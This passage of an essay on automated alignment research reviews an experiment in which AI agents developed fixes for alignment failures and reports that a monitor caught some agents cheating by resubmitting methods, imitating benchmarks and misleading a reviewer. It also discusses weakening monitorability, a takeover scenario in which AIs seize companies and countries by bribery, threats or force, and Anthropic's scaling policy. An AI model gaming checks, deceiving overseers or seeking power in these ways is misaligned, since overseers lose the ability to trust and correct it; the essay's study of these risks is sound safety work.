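A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by doing well on only one. A version of the paper with a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the best methods:

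| Alignment failure | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
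| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% |

The gains also carried over to new tests. For all 10 failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. The methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model. These are the strongest results in the experiment because they make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to beat particular benchmarks.

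The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, against 20% for the human proposals, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. It was also chosen from roughly 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest agents could find promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

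The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but this safeguard was much weaker than it sounds. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did no such damage. In an appendix, however, Chen and colleagues report that scores for following instructions fell for all 10 failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so passing was weak evidence that a model was undamaged.

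Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to Karnofsky's plan. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but here Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

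Anthropic had already seen promising experimental results fail to carry over to its production models. In April 2026, it asked nine copies of Claude to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored the methods by how close the stronger model came to performing as well as one trained on correct answers, and Claude's methods did far better than those of human researchers. But the news site The Decoder reported that the effect vanished when Anthropic tried the best method on its production models.

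### Catching AI researchers that cheat

In the August experiment, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In 10, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of the 39 attempts became a winning method.

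That rate is low, but it includes only detected cheating, as does Karnofsky's chart. The agents, the reviewer that approved their code and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Karnofsky wanted varied AIs to check one another partly for this reason. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

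*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models before their release. The researchers found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are already weakening, some faster than they expected. If so, a company could record fewer incidents in its next model even if the model behaved no better.

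### Research that no benchmark can score

The August experiment does not resolve Karnofsky's main worry because people had already identified the 10 failures and built tests for them. An agent has no benchmark to improve against if a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have made one. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. The power-seeking tests also used a model with about 3 billion parameters that had no prospect of gaining real power, so they cannot show what a much stronger model would do if it had a chance to gain it.

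In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and the engineering work of making a particular AI more aligned. The August agents ran experiments and did some engineering, but people chose the measures. Like Carlsmith, Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual work to be harder to automate. He warns that developers might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, optimising for the best available measure could produce a worse system than following the developers' best judgement about how to train it.

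Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that research done by AI systems could give a company false confidence even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a future AI. An AI trained on people's judgements of such work will tend to make the mistakes those people don't notice.

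Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too. Bowkis and colleagues think the AI versions will be harder to find, partly because AIs make errors that people would not think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later work eventually exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous AI before that happens.

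A company can draw the wrong conclusion from correct studies if it combines them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. With the invented numbers from earlier, three independent passes on the test that is harder to fool would raise the company's confidence from 70% to 99%. But if an AI that fools the test once will fool it every time, three passes provide no more evidence than one, and the company should be only 88% sure.

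Bowkis and colleagues suggest directly measuring how often flawed safety research gets past reviewers. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The share of errors the second team missed would give a rough estimate, at least for errors that current AIs can hide.

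## Pressure to deploy, and how far luck could help

Misleading safety results do the most damage at a company that is already looking for a reason to go ahead. In Karnofsky's failure story, the two people who argue over the safety chart work at such a company. The optimist expects to train a model ten times as big as any existing one within weeks. The other fears a disaster if the company licenses it to military and financial customers. For the optimist, the disaster to prevent is a competitor getting to market first.

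The worried colleague thinks the company should have to show that the risk is low before it continues. The optimist replies that nobody knows how to show this, and rejects every request that follows:

| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| Stop until the company can show that the risk is low | A less cautious company will go ahead |
| Ask the government to regulate every company | Other countries will catch up, and authoritarian leaders will ignore the rules |
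| Tighten security enough to stop foreign spies | It would take too much time |
| Give safety research more money and staff | The company can't spare them |

The optimist can use this argument against anything that takes time or money, however much it would improve safety. The argument is weakest against security measures, because if a foreign government can steal the company's model, staying ahead only gives that government a better model to steal.

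The same argument takes place at many companies, and most of them go ahead. AIs come to manage corporate finances, help politicians write laws and control fleets of military drones, and other AIs build many of these systems. Interpretability improves enough that when researchers examine AIs at random, they find many that appear to be aiming for as much power as they can get without people noticing. Experts still dispute what the readings mean. People around the world call for a halt but don't get one. Eventually AIs run whole companies and countries, either through people who have been bribed or threatened or by force. They may kill off humanity as a nuisance, or people may live on under their control with no way out. Karnofsky called this his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risks, though he expected the details to be wrong.

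People inside the industry now describe similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development everywhere. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A bad enough incident can evidently make a company pause for a while, but Karnofsky feared AIs that would avoid causing visible incidents.

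### Standards, security and a careful leader

Each of Karnofsky's remedies weakens a different part of the optimist's argument. If better alignment research were done in advance, the worried colleague could ask for a few extra tests and a small change to training instead of an indefinite halt. Strong security would prevent a careless group from stealing a careful company's model, though he thought this might be extremely hard.

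Shared standards would let a company slow down without falling behind, because its competitors would have to slow down too. Karnofsky compared them to the US Clean Air Act. Few companies would voluntarily delay a product to reduce pollution, but once the law requires it, they have to if they want to make a profit. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, thought some companies might even lobby for such rules. Some oil companies support a carbon price because it would hurt competitors with dirtier oil more than it would hurt them.

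Karnofsky also hoped for a successful, careful leading company. If it were months ahead, it could put its money, best staff and most capable AIs into safety research and publish the results for everyone to use. Another LessWrong commenter worried that every company would believe it was the careful one and use this to justify building more powerful AI, and doubted that a company would know when to stop and switch to safety. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He thought people who constantly considered the risks should in theory be able to choose a reasonable moment, but that in practice making a pause more likely would take a lot of work. The plan is also difficult because a company gets its lead by developing powerful AI quickly.

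The two readers who extended Karnofsky's exercise in 2022 wanted Magma to care less about being first. They suggested that leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI turns out to be best aligned, no matter who built it. Alignment depends partly on luck, including which line of research a company happens to trust, so the company that spends the most on safety won't always produce the safest AI.

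In their example, Magma has a 10% chance of building an AI that people could trust with the future, and a competitor has a 4% chance. Magma then tests its system, and more than half the time the results push its estimate below 4%, in which case it should prefer to let the competitor go first. Suppose the tests lower the estimate to 2% in 60% of cases and raise it to 22% in the rest (these figures are invented). An agreement to let the competitor go first in the bad cases would increase the overall chance of success from 10% to 11.2% (0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 22%). The gain is modest, and Magma would have to believe bad news about its own product. The readers expected prestige to make deployment hard to resist. They thought Karnofsky would probably accept their plan, since he had argued elsewhere that people focus too much on who wins.

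### Success without dignity

All these remedies require people to make good decisions. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky asks what happens if they mostly don't. The title is a reply to Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was so pessimistic that he had urged people to aim for "death with dignity". Karnofsky assumes that the field working to prevent AI takeover stops growing in size and influence and makes no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he gives the world more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover.

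He starts from the idea that a takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who considers it nearly certain should have to show why. He also thinks that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from up close. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the fact that nobody has set off a nuclear weapon since 1945 except in tests. A bed net with large holes in it may still prevent malaria. In his picture, success could come about like this:

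1. The first AIs that are roughly as capable as people turn out to be easy to align.
2. Because alignment is cheap, most developers do it, and aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones.
3. The aligned AIs find an alignment method that works for stronger systems, help produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or patch so many security holes that people can contain even very capable AIs.
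4. People and aligned AIs use their greater numbers to keep misaligned AIs rare.

Karnofsky found the first step plausible because the best models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting human text, with very little reinforcement learning. Such a model might already understand what its supervisor wants, and a little accurate feedback might be enough to make it act accordingly. He guessed that companies would start to rely more on rewarding results, which would make this less likely. They have since done so, which weakens this part of his case.

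The third step doesn't require safety research to keep up with AI progress for long, since one decisive method or convincing demonstration could be enough. The fourth step is harder to judge. Karnofsky argued that people who want to cause mass destruction appear from time to time but have not managed it on this scale, and that aligned AIs throughout the economy would make it hard for misaligned ones to gain resources. One commenter replied that a single misaligned AI might launch a self-copying space probe that would be very hard to find and stop. Another thought a missile built with the same technology could catch the probe, which would have to slow down before landing. Nobody knows whether attack or defence will be easier with technologies that don't exist yet.

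### The objections he considered

Karnofsky lists three common reasons for thinking his picture is hopeless, and thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right:

- AIs could become far more capable than people so quickly that nobody has aligned human-level systems to help.
- AIs might not be able to reach human level without forming dangerous aims, as Soares argued.
- Attack could be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

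He took the first quite seriously. He thought there might be only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. If AIs speed up AI research, the result could be many more AIs of the same ability or much more capable ones. More capable AIs are the more dangerous outcome, and he considered it the more likely one.

Several objections can leave poor odds even if each is less than 50% likely to be right. If three independent objections each had a 49% chance of being right, all three would be wrong only about 13% of the time (0.51³). That just supports "more than 10%", but leaves little room for anything else to go wrong. At 30% each, all three would be wrong about 34% of the time. The chance would be higher if the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which seems likely because all three depend on how AI abilities develop.

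A LessWrong commenter agreed that pessimists have the burden of proof, but thought that history supports a gloomier starting point. The commenter argued that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have rarely shown much foresight about the long-term effects, and that social media companies made few efforts to prevent harm to society, as did the food industry with obesity. If people have never really controlled technological progress, they would have to start for AI to go well, and the commenter found it far-fetched that this would happen by luck.

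These examples support Karnofsky's expectation that society will handle AI badly. They are weaker evidence that bad handling leads to a takeover, because none of those technologies could have taken control from people. The commenter also had a stricter standard for success than Karnofsky, since a world can avoid an AI takeover and still turn out badly. They agreed that arguments about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve should count for much more than a starting point based on history.

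Other commenters thought the world had already been lucky, because language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, which many people had expected to be difficult. But an AI can know what people value without caring about it. One commenter pointed out that models also learn ambition and competitiveness from human writing, and that people with unchecked power usually treat others badly.

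Karnofsky's 2022 and 2025 estimates cover different outcomes, so they don't show that he changed his mind. His 2022 range of 10% to 90% was for an AI takeover in the Magma scenario. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave roughly even odds that things would go well, but that estimate also covers other risks, since people could do terrible things with AI that obeys them. Even odds would fit, for example, a 30% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of some other disaster.

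### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

By 2025, Karnofsky was helping a real company, Anthropic, decide what to do about its competitors. His main job from January that year was the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. He had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the general idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic's original policy used if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain dangerous capability, the company had to have certain safeguards ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't get adequate safeguards in place in time.

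Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

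Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that strict thresholds were distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require it to pause or slow down, which could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and, he thought, would do the public little good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities or that safeguards would be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

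That is much the same danger as in his failure story, because a company with strong reasons to go ahead was judging its own evidence of risk. Removing the penalty should make it easier to report a danger honestly, but also means Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it reports one.

Karnofsky also argued that a company may be unable to show that its AI is safe long before it can convince anyone that the AI is dangerous. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to create weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected a company that paused alone in this situation to look alarmist and help its competitors. He thought a pause might be right in other circumstances, but he didn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

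He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would prefer to hold back together but each gains by going ahead. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If they don't want even a universal slowdown, Anthropic can't get them to join one by promising to hold back. Karnofsky accepted that governments can't leave the problem to the companies.

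Karnofsky thought public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He believed, for example, that Anthropic's work on jailbreaks would have achieved less without the RSP. He conceded that version 3.0 of the RSP does not force a company to write a good roadmap or risk report. He hoped that outsiders would compare companies' reports and put pressure on those with weak ones.

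### The dispute over version 3.0

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but still thought it had broken them and that this would make future agreements between companies harder. In his view, there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". The previous policy's escape clause applied when another developer had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was now willing to cross such a threshold first. He also quoted its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The optimist in Karnofsky's story makes almost the same argument.

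In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to face consequences for breaking a promise. He excluded Karnofsky from this complaint because he had found him clear and consistent.

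Another commenter disagreed and cited Karnofsky's earlier report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which describes commitments by companies to delay AI development or deployment if they need more time to prepare safeguards. Karnofsky answered that he had always hoped such commitments would lead to regulation, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses too. The report does suggest letting a company stop following its commitments if a competitor that ignores them is close to building a more capable model.

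The record mostly supports Karnofsky about his own position. That doesn't resolve the complaint of people who relied on what Anthropic's employees told them, and he accepts that the company gave the impression that it had bound itself. Another commenter argued that he treated weak political support for a slowdown as fixed, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly dismissed the idea of a pause. The criticism seems fair, since a leading company can influence what politicians consider possible.

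Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, though this clarification doesn't require it to.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic soon used some of this freedom. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a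 race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The delay is some evidence against the optimist in Karnofsky's story, because a leading company accepted a competitive disadvantage that no law or agreement required. It also modestly supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Whether six weeks is long enough is debatable.

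Lifland (2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

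Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

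Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI systems speeding up the research. If he is right, Magma's head start of 6 months to 2 years is far too short.
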